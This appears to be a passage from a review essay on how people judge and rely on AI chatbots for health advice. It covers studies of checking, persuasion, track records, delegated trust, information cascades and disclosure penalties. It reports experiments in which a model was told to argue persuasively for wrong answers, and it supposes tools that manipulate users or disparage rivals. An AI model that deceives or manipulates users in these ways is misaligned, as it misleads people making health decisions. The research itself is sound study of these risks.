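A browser extension recorded what participants did. Eighty-two visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. The same people tended to check regardless of the question or whether the chatbot was right, so checking looked more like a habit than a response to a doubtful answer. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

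These figures probably overstate ordinary checking. The page had a web-search button beside the chatbot, and participants knew the extension was recording the sites they visited. Most people who began the survey left once they learned they had to install the extension. Ding and colleagues gave people less encouragement and saw far less checking. Participants inspected a citation for just under 10 per cent of the answers that had one (193 of 1,976), even counting hovering over a link as an inspection. Fewer than half of those who saw citations inspected any.

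Self-reports about health are closer to the lower figure. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 said they had cross-checked the information, and 30 said they had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Some of those who did not check may have had no plan to act on what they read, and 63 users are also too few to give a precise rate.

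Checking does not always improve the answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. Consulting a second AI tool seems to have reassured people about good answers more than it helped them correct bad ones, as one would expect if different models make the same mistakes. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, so these results may not apply to questions that one good reference page would settle.

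Other experiments point to the same difficulty. Yazan and colleagues cite five by Aslett and others, in which searching the web about false or misleading news articles made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate them as true. Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on medical questions, led by Sunnie Kim, in which participants could consult other sources. Web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with access to the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

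### From a good answer to a good decision

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the question and set out the possible answers. But a patient has to describe her own case, and a chatbot cannot allow for a medicine she forgets to mention. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested this with 1,298 people in Britain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants read about someone's symptoms and circumstances, then said what condition might be responsible and what the person should do. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

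Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. The figures for people who consulted the same models were below 34.5 per cent and 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group's.

Part of the loss came from details people left out, and part from relevant suggestions they did not take up. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these failures. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but only tests with people can show whether their users make better decisions.

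### Rejecting answers that are right

People also turn down good advice, often because it does not sound right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient got advice from a nurse or an AI system. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting down on saturated fat to lower cholesterol. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as keeping full-fat dairy and cutting down on carbohydrates. On a five-point credibility scale, participants rated the expected advice 3.46 on average and the surprising advice 3.12. This gap was about as large as the one between ratings of the nurse and the AI systems.

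The gap was 0.20 points for the advice about cholesterol and 0.48 points in a second scenario about chest pain. Landrum and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher risk, which they expected to make people rely more on intuition. In the chest pain scenario, the expected advice was to seek emergency care, and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. A better reason for the larger gap may be that mistaken reassurance about chest pain could be fatal, while a needless trip to hospital does much less harm. As with the supplement, it is sensible to want stronger support before accepting a reassuring answer. This defence is weaker in the cholesterol scenario, where someone who believes only the advice she expected will miss the advice that could have changed her mind.

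Yazan and colleagues found another kind of underreliance. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This made them slightly less accurate overall, because they lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by rejecting mistakes. But they gave their views on difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already disagreed with the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and others in which some people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than humans.

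Earlier research focused on this reluctance. In 2015 Dietvorst and others used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's readiness to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the alternative. In 2019 Logg and others reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". People in their studies gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. In most of this work, the advice was a numerical estimate or a fixed choice. A chatbot can also argue for its answer and reply to objections, so researchers have had to re-examine how people respond when the answer turns out to be wrong.

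### Four experiments on learning from experience

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from a chatbot's record, and whether they can do so without being told which of its answers were right.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Students got about half of the questions right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed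 one argued for the right answer twice. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

The first experiment had 123 psychology students, who learned the correct answer after every conversation. They had been so unsure about the fifth question that the researchers would have expected about 40 per cent to switch answers by chance. When the adviser had a helpful record, 95 per cent switched, compared with 80 per cent after a mixed record and 61 per cent after an unhelpful one. Feedback made a difference, but most students still gave way to an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row. As a group, they rated this adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. In the fifth conversation the advisers were right for about half of the students, and they were no more persuasive when right than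 when wrong. Overall, 51 per cent of the students had the correct answer before that conversation and 47 per cent had it afterwards.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students but gave them no feedback. The effect of the adviser's record disappeared. In the fifth conversation 90 per cent switched after a helpful record, 88 per cent after a mixed one and 89 per cent after an unhelpful one.

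These students could, to some extent, tell good arguments from bad. In their first conversation, 88 per cent of those who disagreed with the adviser came to agree with it when it was right, compared with 54 per cent when it was wrong. Afterwards they estimated that the helpful adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others. But they did not apply this judgment to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sometimes sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

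In the third experiment, the researchers tested both conditions in one study by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some students talked with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The last question was now the one each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer.

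| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, adviser right four times before** | 67% | 38% |
| **Conversation, adviser wrong four times before** | 21% | 48% |
| **Hint, right four times before** | 25% | 19% |
| **Hint, wrong four times before** | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance, so the consistently wrong adviser was about as persuasive as the consistently right one. When students received feedback, an adviser's bad record kept most of them from being misled.

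The 67 per cent measures how often an adviser with a perfect record talked students out of a correct answer. Those students were not necessarily unreasonable. The feedback had shown them that the adviser was right four times out of four and that their own confident answers were right only twice. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a short record by adding one imagined success and one imagined failure, gives the adviser a 5 in 6 chance of being right next time and the student an even chance. By that estimate it made sense to defer. The students lost out because the researchers had arranged for the record to mislead them, but a good track record can mislead people wherever they rely on one.

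Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments fit this, since without feedback people were about as easy to persuade as they were after seeing a perfect record. The third fits less well, because feedback made the unhelpful adviser 27 points less persuasive but also made the helpful one 29 points more persuasive. When people are sure of their own answers, a good record seems to increase trust as well as preserve it.

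Some students also relied too little on the hints. During the first four rounds, some who were confidently wrong saw correct hints that gave an answer but no argument, and feedback confirmed each time that the hint had been right. By the fourth round, only 28 per cent of those who disagreed with the hint followed it, no more than at the start.

### Human advisers, confidence and the limits of the experiments

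The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online, and 263 of them made the decisions, all of whom received feedback. Over the five conversations, they ended up with the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and a human adviser's answer 65 per cent of the time. In the last conversation, 90 per cent switched to the model's answer after a helpful record and 55 per cent after a mixed one. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

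The human advisers were other participants, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them a side to argue. They often knew no more than the people they were advising, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when defending the right answer, they said something false in 35 per cent of conversations. A person who turns out to be right but gives a bad reason may get little credit for being right. The comparison therefore shows that a fluent language model is more persuasive than an uninformed stranger, but not whether it is more persuasive than a pharmacist.

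Human advisers persuaded 65 per cent of people when they were right and 33 per cent when they were wrong, while GPT-5 persuaded 78 per cent when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. The gap between right and wrong advice was larger for human advisers, but the experiment was too small to establish that this was more than chance.

Jones and colleagues then combined data from all four experiments to see when a language model was more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Its success rate was about 17 percentage points higher when it argued for the truth against people who were 90 per cent confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point higher against people who were 50 per cent confident. So someone who consults a chatbot because she does not know the answer is almost as likely to be persuaded by a false argument as by a true one. Confidence was not a reliable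 sign of being right either, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, though people who like to think hard about things were slightly harder to persuade.

Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser had misled them. In the first experiment, they thought the unhelpful adviser was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been told to argue for wrong answers. Someone who mistakes deliberate steering for ordinary error may not be cautious enough about the system's later answers.

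All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from students at one American university. Participants had little reason to care about the outcome, because the questions were puzzles with two options and correct answers earned no money. All five conversations took place in one session, whereas people may use a chatbot for years. The researchers also instructed the model to persuade, while an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake might express some doubt or abandon the mistake when the user objects. Because of these differences, the experiments could overestimate the share of people who would be persuaded in everyday use. There is less reason to doubt the effect of feedback, which appeared in a comparison of the first two experiments and again in the third, which assigned feedback at random.

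Outside a laboratory, feedback is rarely as quick or clear. Even if the woman had a bleed after months on the supplement, the cause could be the supplement, a change in her dose or something unrelated.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

She does get feedback on other things. If she uses the same chatbot to correct her emails, she can see for herself that it does this well, and she may then expect it to do well with drug interactions.

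Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied this kind of carry-over with 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Participants used one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, they either accepted the system's output or acted on their own. The researchers set the system's accuracy separately for each task and tracked participants' estimates of it. For every 10 points higher a participant's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

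Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in expecting a rational user to reset her beliefs when the task changes. A system that writes grammatically may well be better at other tasks than one that does not, so it is reasonable for her to carry over some of her beliefs. How much she should carry over depends on how closely a system's accuracy on one task predicts its accuracy on the other, which she has no way to know.

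Within a task, participants also revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' theorem would require. One standard way to calculate the right revision treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a record of earlier answers. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 80 per cent, as if she had already seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. She then sees 10 more answers, of which 5 are right. Her combined record is 13 right out of 20, so her estimate should fall to 65 per cent. If she moves only half as far, it will fall only to 72.5 per cent.

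This slowness contrasts with algorithm aversion, in which a few visible errors made people lose more trust than the evidence justified. It is closer to the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which most students still followed an adviser after four failures. Carry-over can also make people trust too little. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

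For the woman, carry-over and missing feedback make each other worse. Suppose the chatbot corrects her emails well for months, and her estimate of its accuracy at that task rises from 70 to 90 per cent. If she resembles the participants in this experiment, her starting estimate for a new task will be 6 to 8 points higher. She might then put the chance that "safe" is the right answer at 96 per cent instead of 90. If a bleed would be 19 times as bad as the supplement is good, she needs to be more than 95 per cent sure it's safe to justify taking it. She is now above that threshold because of the emails, although they taught her nothing about how well the chatbot answers questions about drugs.

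## Delegated trust: relying on someone else's judgement of the system

The woman taking the blood thinner knows no pharmacology, so she cannot tell whether "safe" is the right answer. But she may know a good deal about the people who use, check or vouch for the system, so it can be sensible for her to rely on their judgement of it. How much this delegated trust helps her depends on what those people have done.

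### Using, checking, vouching and being seen to use

The woman's pharmacist might use the chatbot for her, adding the dose and her other medicines to the question and passing on the reply. This may well produce a better answer, because patients often leave out details that matter, but it doesn't mean anyone has tested the reply.

A nurse might check an answer the woman already has by looking up the supplement in a reference book. The nurse's approval is evidence about this particular answer.

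A medicines regulator might vouch for the chatbot in general, for example by approving it for questions about drug interactions. The regulator's staff have never seen the woman's question. Their approval is evidence about how often the chatbot gets questions of that kind right.

Many of her neighbours might also use the chatbot to ask about their own prescriptions. None of them has told her that the chatbot is reliable, but she may infer that they have found it reliable because they use it.

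If a pharmacist glances at a screen and says "that's fine", the person asking may not know whether the pharmacist consulted a reference work, remembered the answer from her training or read out what a chatbot produced.

### Why trust does not pass along a chain by itself

If a patient trusts her nurse and the nurse trusts a chatbot, it doesn't follow that the patient should trust the chatbot, because people trust one another for particular things. The patient trusts the nurse to take blood properly and to tell her the truth. The nurse's trust in the chatbot is a judgement about software, and the nurse may be no better at such judgements than the patient.

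Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts works only if the person being deferred to has good reason for her belief. A nurse who trusts a chatbot because it writes clearly has no good reason to believe its answer about a supplement, so the argument does not justify deferring to her, however sincere she is.

Doubt also accumulates when every link is fairly strong. Suppose the nurse relies on the pharmacist, who relies on a professional body's recommendation, which relies on a test of the chatbot. If the woman is 90 per cent sure of each link, and the links fail independently, she should be only 73 per cent sure that all three hold. If one fails, the chatbot's answer could still be right, but the chain would no longer give her a reason to think so.

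### When an intermediary's word is worth having

An intermediary's approval helps the woman only if the intermediary is competent on this question. A cardiologist may know a great deal about blood thinners but very little about herbal products.

The intermediary must also have checked the answer. The woman can't judge how good the nurse's check was, but she can ask where the nurse looked it up. Even without knowing pharmacology, she can see why "The interaction database, this morning" is a better reply than "these systems are very good now".

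Approval of an AI answer counts for less when the person or organisation giving it has an interest that conflicts with the user's. The pharmacy may sell the supplement, or a clinic may have bought the chatbot to take fewer phone calls. Lack of time can have a similar effect, because even an honest nurse with a long queue saves a few minutes each time she approves an answer without checking it.

Finally, the intermediary must be vouching for the specific use in question. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that the system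 was wrong, and Durán notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its claims from the start. Still, a Danish patient would have been unwise to rely on an American hospital's praise. Similarly, a regulator who has tested a chatbot's answers about prescription drugs has not vouched for its answers about herbal supplements.

### A chain in numbers

We can calculate the value of a check. Suppose the chatbot is right 85 per cent of the time on questions like the woman's, and equally often when it answers "safe". Suppose also that a nurse who checks its answers approves 95 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

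Out of 2,000 answers, 1,700 are right and 300 are wrong. The nurse passes 1,615 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so about 95 per cent of what she passes is right (1,615 out of 1,705). Her check cuts the errors that reach patients from 300 to 90, but she also rejects 85 right answers, which make up 29 per cent of all the answers she rejects.

Suppose that half of all nurses only appear to check answers and pass every one. If each group gets 2,000 answers, patients receive 3,705 in total, of which 3,315 (about 89 per cent) are right. A patient who cannot tell the two kinds of nurse apart has to use this figure for both, so the careless nurses reduce the value of the careful ones' approval.

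| Who has passed the answer | Odds that it is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or someone who merely repeats it | 5.7 to 1 | 85% |
| A nurse who may or may not have checked (half do) | 8.5 to 1 | 89% |
| A nurse who checked | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Two nurses who checked and make independent mistakes | 57 to 1 | 98% |

The difference between 89 and 95 per cent can decide what the woman should do. In the earlier example, where a bleed would be ten times as bad as the supplement is good, she needed odds better than 10 to 1. A real check gives her those odds, but a nurse's approval does not if half of all nurses only pretend to check. It would still be enough if up to about a third of them pretended. These proportions are invented, and only studies of working professionals can show what the real ones are.

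Someone who repeats an answer without checking it adds no evidence that it is right, and neither does a chatbot that copies another. If the nurse repeats what a pharmacist found by checking, the woman benefits only from the pharmacist's check. Two people who do check may also add less than the table suggests, because they can make the same mistake. Nurses who use the same out-of-date reference book will miss the same drug interaction, and a nurse who "checks" by asking a second chatbot may get the same wrong answer, because different models share some mistakes.

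### Knowing who knows

The woman therefore has to choose her intermediaries well. Philosophers call the ability to recognise experts meta-expertise. A person can have it without being an expert, like the friend in the earlier example who chose good chatbots but knew no pharmacology. A group can have it too, if the members whom the others consult most have the most accurate beliefs. Coady suggested in 2012 that experts can usually recognise one another because they work together. If he is right, the woman could find out whom other pharmacists turn to for advice and ask that person which chatbot to use.

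In *Track Records*, Huang tests this idea with a computer simulation. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. Each tosses the coin once per round and revises her beliefs, with varying amounts of random error. They can all see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. Huang made these conditions unrealistically good. Real novices seldom see an expert's full record and could not score it if they did.

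When the simulated scientists only ranked one another and formed their beliefs alone, those with the highest standing soon tended to have the most accurate beliefs. Huang then let them also partly adopt the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. Averaged over 600 runs, their beliefs became less accurate overall, and standing became a much poorer guide to accuracy.

In Huang's explanation, some scientists lead by luck in the early rounds, and the others move towards their opinions. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, a scientist who believes the figure is 40 per cent will have a better record than one who correctly believes it is 60 per cent whenever tails outnumber heads. This happens 35 per cent of the time after 3 tosses but only about 7 per cent of the time after 51. Once everyone believes nearly the same thing, their predictions are nearly the same too,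 so it is hard to tell who is more accurate, even from a long record.

In one variation, the scientists waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone. Their accuracy improved greatly once they started listening, though standing again became a poorer guide to accuracy as opinions converged. In another, half of them chose their advisers at random, which helped less because they also listened to some people with poor records. Neither remedy is easy to apply outside a simulation. People often can't wait for a long record, and each person does better by consulting those who look best, even though the group needs some members to choose differently.

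The loss of accuracy is more serious than the loss of meta-expertise because, as Huang acknowledges, whom one consults matters less when everyone holds almost the same view. The loss of accuracy depends on the rules of the simulation, in which each scientist consults a fixed share of the community and hears only conclusions, not the tosses behind them. Huang discusses a 2022 model by Bruner and Holman that had a better outcome, partly because its members learned slowly whom to consult and so first explored almost at random for a long time.

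The simulation gives the woman a reason to ask how a recommendation came about. If most of the pharmacists in her town recommend the same chatbot, they may each have tried several chatbots and reached the same conclusion, or they may have followed two enthusiasts who had a good first month with it.

### Whether anyone can vouch for an opaque system

A nurse can check a chatbot's answer against a reference book without knowing how the chatbot produced it. But someone who vouches for the chatbot in general vouches for answers that nobody has checked. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that anyone is in a position to vouch for a chatbot in this way.

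Her argument is about scientists, who depend on colleagues' work that they lack the training to check. She agrees with Hardwig that they must therefore trust one another, and she means trust in Baier's demanding sense, in which only someone capable of betrayal can be trusted. This account has extended easily to instruments, because somebody has understood each one and could answer for it. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

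Many AI systems break this pattern because their computations are too fast and complex for any human to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes essentially epistemically opaque. The biologist could learn how microscopes work, but no amount of study would let anyone, including the developers, survey every relevant step of these computations. Users therefore cannot rely on a person who fully understands the system, because no such person exists.

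Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch of psychedelic colours that the researcher Tom Brown and his colleagues designed. When they placed it in a scene, image-recognition systems labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it. It is still not entirely clear why this worked. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake with an equally obscure cause.

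She is also concerned about value judgements. Any source that answers "safe" or "not safe" has in effect decided how much evidence of bleeding is enough for a warning. The woman could ask a pharmacist to defend their threshold. If a chatbot's training set the threshold in a way that nobody chose or can describe, she may have no one to ask.

The main reply is that tested reliability can stand in for understanding. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this reply in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which are opaque in the same way. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that produces true results most of the time. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso drinker, who doesn't need to know how the machine works. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good,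 whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

Someone still has to show that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for this. Researchers can check that the program does its mathematics correctly and that its results match measurements of the world. They can also see whether differently built models agree, look at which methods have succeeded or failed before, and draw on expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own and give more weight to formal checks and comparison with measurements. For the woman, this means that an expert's good opinion of a chatbot counts for less than a test of it.

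Durán argues that high accuracy in one test is not enough either. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals by their ID photographs with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán denies that this result justified believing that a particular person was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions and the network had no connection to any accepted knowledge about criminality. A strict reliabilist might answer that a method that really is right 95 per cent of the time needs no further support. Durán's stronger objection, mentioned only in passing, is that the accuracy might not hold for a larger and more varied set of photographs. Background knowledge matters because it helps to predict whether a test result will hold for new cases.

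Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that it treats reliance as if it were trust and leaves out responsibility. Durán and Formanek require the methods that establish reliability to be reliable themselves. Establishing that requires further methods, and they admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

Ortmann (2025) later addressed the missing responsibility in *Of Opaque Oracles*, using the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that scientists don't need to trust such a system, but they do need good evidence that it is reliable in the context at hand, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it properly. These researchers can be honest or dishonest, careful or careless, and others can hold them to account. So the chain can end with a responsible person, although that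 person tested the system and doesn't understand its mechanism.

*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) objects that Koskinen asks more of AI than of people. A radiologist who sees signs of Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan can point to the relevant region, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, but she can't fully explain her own thinking, because human minds are opaque too. Koskinen answers that a scientist can publish reasons which others can assess without knowing how she thought of them, and that explanations built afterwards for an AI system do not offer this. Peters thinks they sometimes can. If an explanation singles out certain features of an image, for example, developers can hide those features and see whether the system's performance drops. He does not think reliability is enough, and also wants explanations that are reasonably faithful to the system and subject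 experts involved in its design. He treats trust as a matter of degree, so some remaining uncertainty lowers it without ruling it out.

The reliabilist reply seems good enough for the woman's purposes. She never understood how her pharmacist reaches a judgement, and a regulator that has tested the chatbot on a thousand interaction questions can tell her something useful even if it can't explain any of the answers. But Koskinen's argument still limits what a tester can promise. An engineer who understands a bridge can predict how it will behave under an untried load, whereas someone who has only tested an opaque system can vouch only for cases like those in the test. The toaster patch shows that it may be hard to know in advance which cases are alike.

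*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that the result of a reliability comparison can depend on how general the comparison is. A chatbot might be more accurate than the pharmacist on drug questions as a whole but less accurate on herbal products. Developers also update their systems, so a regulator's test in spring may not apply to the version the woman uses in autumn.

### What other people's use shows

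Suppose nobody has checked or vouched for the chatbot, but everyone on the woman's street uses it. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that such popularity can be weak evidence of quality, even if everyone behaves sensibly. They described what economists now call an information cascade, in which people follow those who acted before them and disregard their own evidence.

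Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to be good or poor. Each neighbour has some private evidence, perhaps from trying it once, that points to the truth 70 per cent of the time. They decide in turn whether to use it, and each can see what the earlier ones chose but not why.

Anna goes first. Her evidence is favourable, so she uses the chatbot. Boris sees this and has favourable evidence of his own, so he uses it too. (If his evidence had been unfavourable, it would have cancelled out Anna's, and we can assume he would have followed his own.) Carla's evidence is unfavourable, but she can infer that Anna and Boris both had favourable evidence, and two pieces in favour outweigh one against. She should be 70 per cent confident that the chatbot is good, so she uses it as well. David sees three users, but he realises that Carla would have joined whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing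 from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as Carla and does what she did, as does everyone after him.

When the hundredth neighbour signs up, the neighbours' choices still reflect only the evidence that Anna and Boris had. The woman should therefore put the odds that the chatbot is good at 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 per cent. If she assumed that just ten neighbours had judged independently, she would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1. If the chatbot is poor, there is still a 16 per cent chance that the whole street will end up using it.

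Real neighbours talk to each other, so they pass on some of their reasons. But they may use a chatbot because it is free or came with the phone, and then their use is not even evidence that they think well of it. The woman would like to know how many of them decided from their own evidence. Coady's point about people who judge forecasters well applies to those neighbours and not to the ones who copied them.

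This kind of cascade is easy to overturn because so little evidence supports it. Suppose a consumer group publishes a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, and reports that the chatbot is poor. The odds that the chatbot is good fall from 5.4 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1. The next neighbour will then rely on her own evidence again, and useful information will start to accumulate.

### Trust lock-in

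Popularity may be harder to overturn when the product influences what people learn about it. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of rapid AI progress, calls one such outcome "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and widely adopted tools gain further trust. This is usually harmless, but a tool that doesn't deserve its early trust could become very hard to displace, even after better ones exist.

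Forethought describes two ways this could happen. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that appears neutral but manipulates its users. More likely, a mediocre tool could win users before it had good competitors. Its owner's commercial interests could then lead it to praise itself and disparage its rivals. The woman would face this second problem if she asked her chatbot whether another one was better at drug interactions.

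Habit can have the same result even when the answers are unbiased. Huang discusses a 2007 model by Kevin Zollman in which people choose between two options and stop trying the one that seems worse. If early bad luck makes the better option look worse, nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Similarly, people who have settled on one chatbot seldom find out what another would have told them.

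Forethought presents trust lock-in as a risk but gives no data on how often it has happened. Popular technologies sometimes lose their users, and people can switch chatbots in a minute. The risk also depends on the task. Forethought expects forecasting tools to earn trust through visible track records, and is most concerned about tools that tell people which claims are misinformation, where errors are harder to demonstrate. Questions about drug interactions fall between the two, since trials and case reports can show that an answer was wrong but individual patients rarely can. Forethought does not conclude that careful developers should hold back, because some tool will have the first-mover advantage anyway. It mainly proposes making such tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes about which of them deserve trust.

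*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on political misinformation, suggests a different protection. It argues that the public gets more trustworthy information from many human intermediaries who contest one another's claims than from an AI system placed above them all. Part of the argument is that the builders of such a system reason in a circle. They must know that its method is reliable to know that the claims it flags are false, and vice versa. The circle is easier to escape in pharmacology, where researchers can check answers against trial results. The case for many intermediaries still applies to the woman, provided that they reach their views separately. If her pharmacist, her nurse and her favourite health website all consult the same chatbot, their agreement may come from a single source.

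## Doctors, journalists and organisations that use AI for others

Suppose the pharmacist mentions that a chatbot helped her answer the woman's question about the supplement. The woman will probably trust the answer less, and perhaps the pharmacist too. Whether the woman should depends on how many of the chatbot's mistakes the pharmacist catches. But customers may trust a careful pharmacist who admits to using AI less than a careless one who uses it without telling them.

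### The same advice under different labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people written exchanges in which a patient asked about stopping smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and got a reply. Everyone read the same replies, but a third of the participants believed a doctor had written them, a third a chatbot, and a third a doctor working with AI.

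Both labels that mentioned AI lowered people's ratings of how reliable and empathetic the advice was, but not of how easy it was to understand. The effects were small. A randomly chosen reader from the "doctor" group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the "AI" group about 58 times in 100, against 50 if the label made no difference. In the second study, which used a representative British sample, people were also less willing to follow advice they thought involved AI. Advice labelled "human + AI" fared no better than advice labelled as AI alone.

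Reis and colleagues call this a bias against AI. ChatGPT wrote the replies and a doctor then edited and checked them, so one of the two labels that people marked down was accurate. But the readers could not judge the replies for themselves, and expecting less from a chatbot than from a doctor isn't obviously unreasonable. Showing a bias would require evidence that people discount AI advice by more than its error rate justifies, which the experiment did not measure.

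Later work has mostly found the same preference. Landrum and colleagues surveyed Americans, who found advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI system. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Sun and others in which people trusted health information more when it was written by a language model than by a human, but also trusted it more when it was labelled as human than as AI.

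The penalty extends to doctors themselves. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements differed only in their statements about AI, and participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

| What the advertisement said | Trustworthiness | Competence | Willingness to book |
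|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about AI** | 3.88 | 3.85 | 3.61 |
| **AI for administration** | 3.66 | 3.71 | 3.32 |
| **AI for diagnosis** | 3.62 | 3.66 | 3.16 |
| **AI for treatment** | 3.61 | 3.58 | 3.15 |

The differences between the three uses of AI could be due to chance. Administrative use lowered trust in the doctors nearly as much as diagnostic use did, which is odd because software that handles appointments has little bearing on whether a diagnosis is right. Part of the drop may come from advertising any new tool. The experiment can't rule this out, because no group saw a doctor who advertised a new tool other than AI.

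People react less uniformly when they learn what the AI did. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that asked 1,059 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The doctor used no AI, AI that only highlighted features of the retinal images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 without AI. It was not significantly different with highlighting, at 5.37, but was significantly lower with a suggested diagnosis, at 5.00.

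The second experiment also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. When she saw it alongside the images, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When she formed her own view first, the gap was only about 0.18 points and no longer significant. Many participants said they feared a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. Most were in their twenties and all were responding to an imagined visit, but older Americans may feel much the same. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 American adults, 63 per cent placed most trust in a doctor diagnosing alone, 27 per cent in a doctor who then asks AI for a second opinion, and 8 per cent in AI diagnosing first with a doctor checking.

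### The disclosure dilemma

Like doctors, other professionals are judged more harshly when they admit that they use AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on professors, managers, analysts, investment funds and others. In all of them, people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* puts the drop at 16 per cent among students, 18 per cent among investors and 20 per cent among a designer's clients. Trust fell even when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory. It also fell among people who liked technology, but by less.

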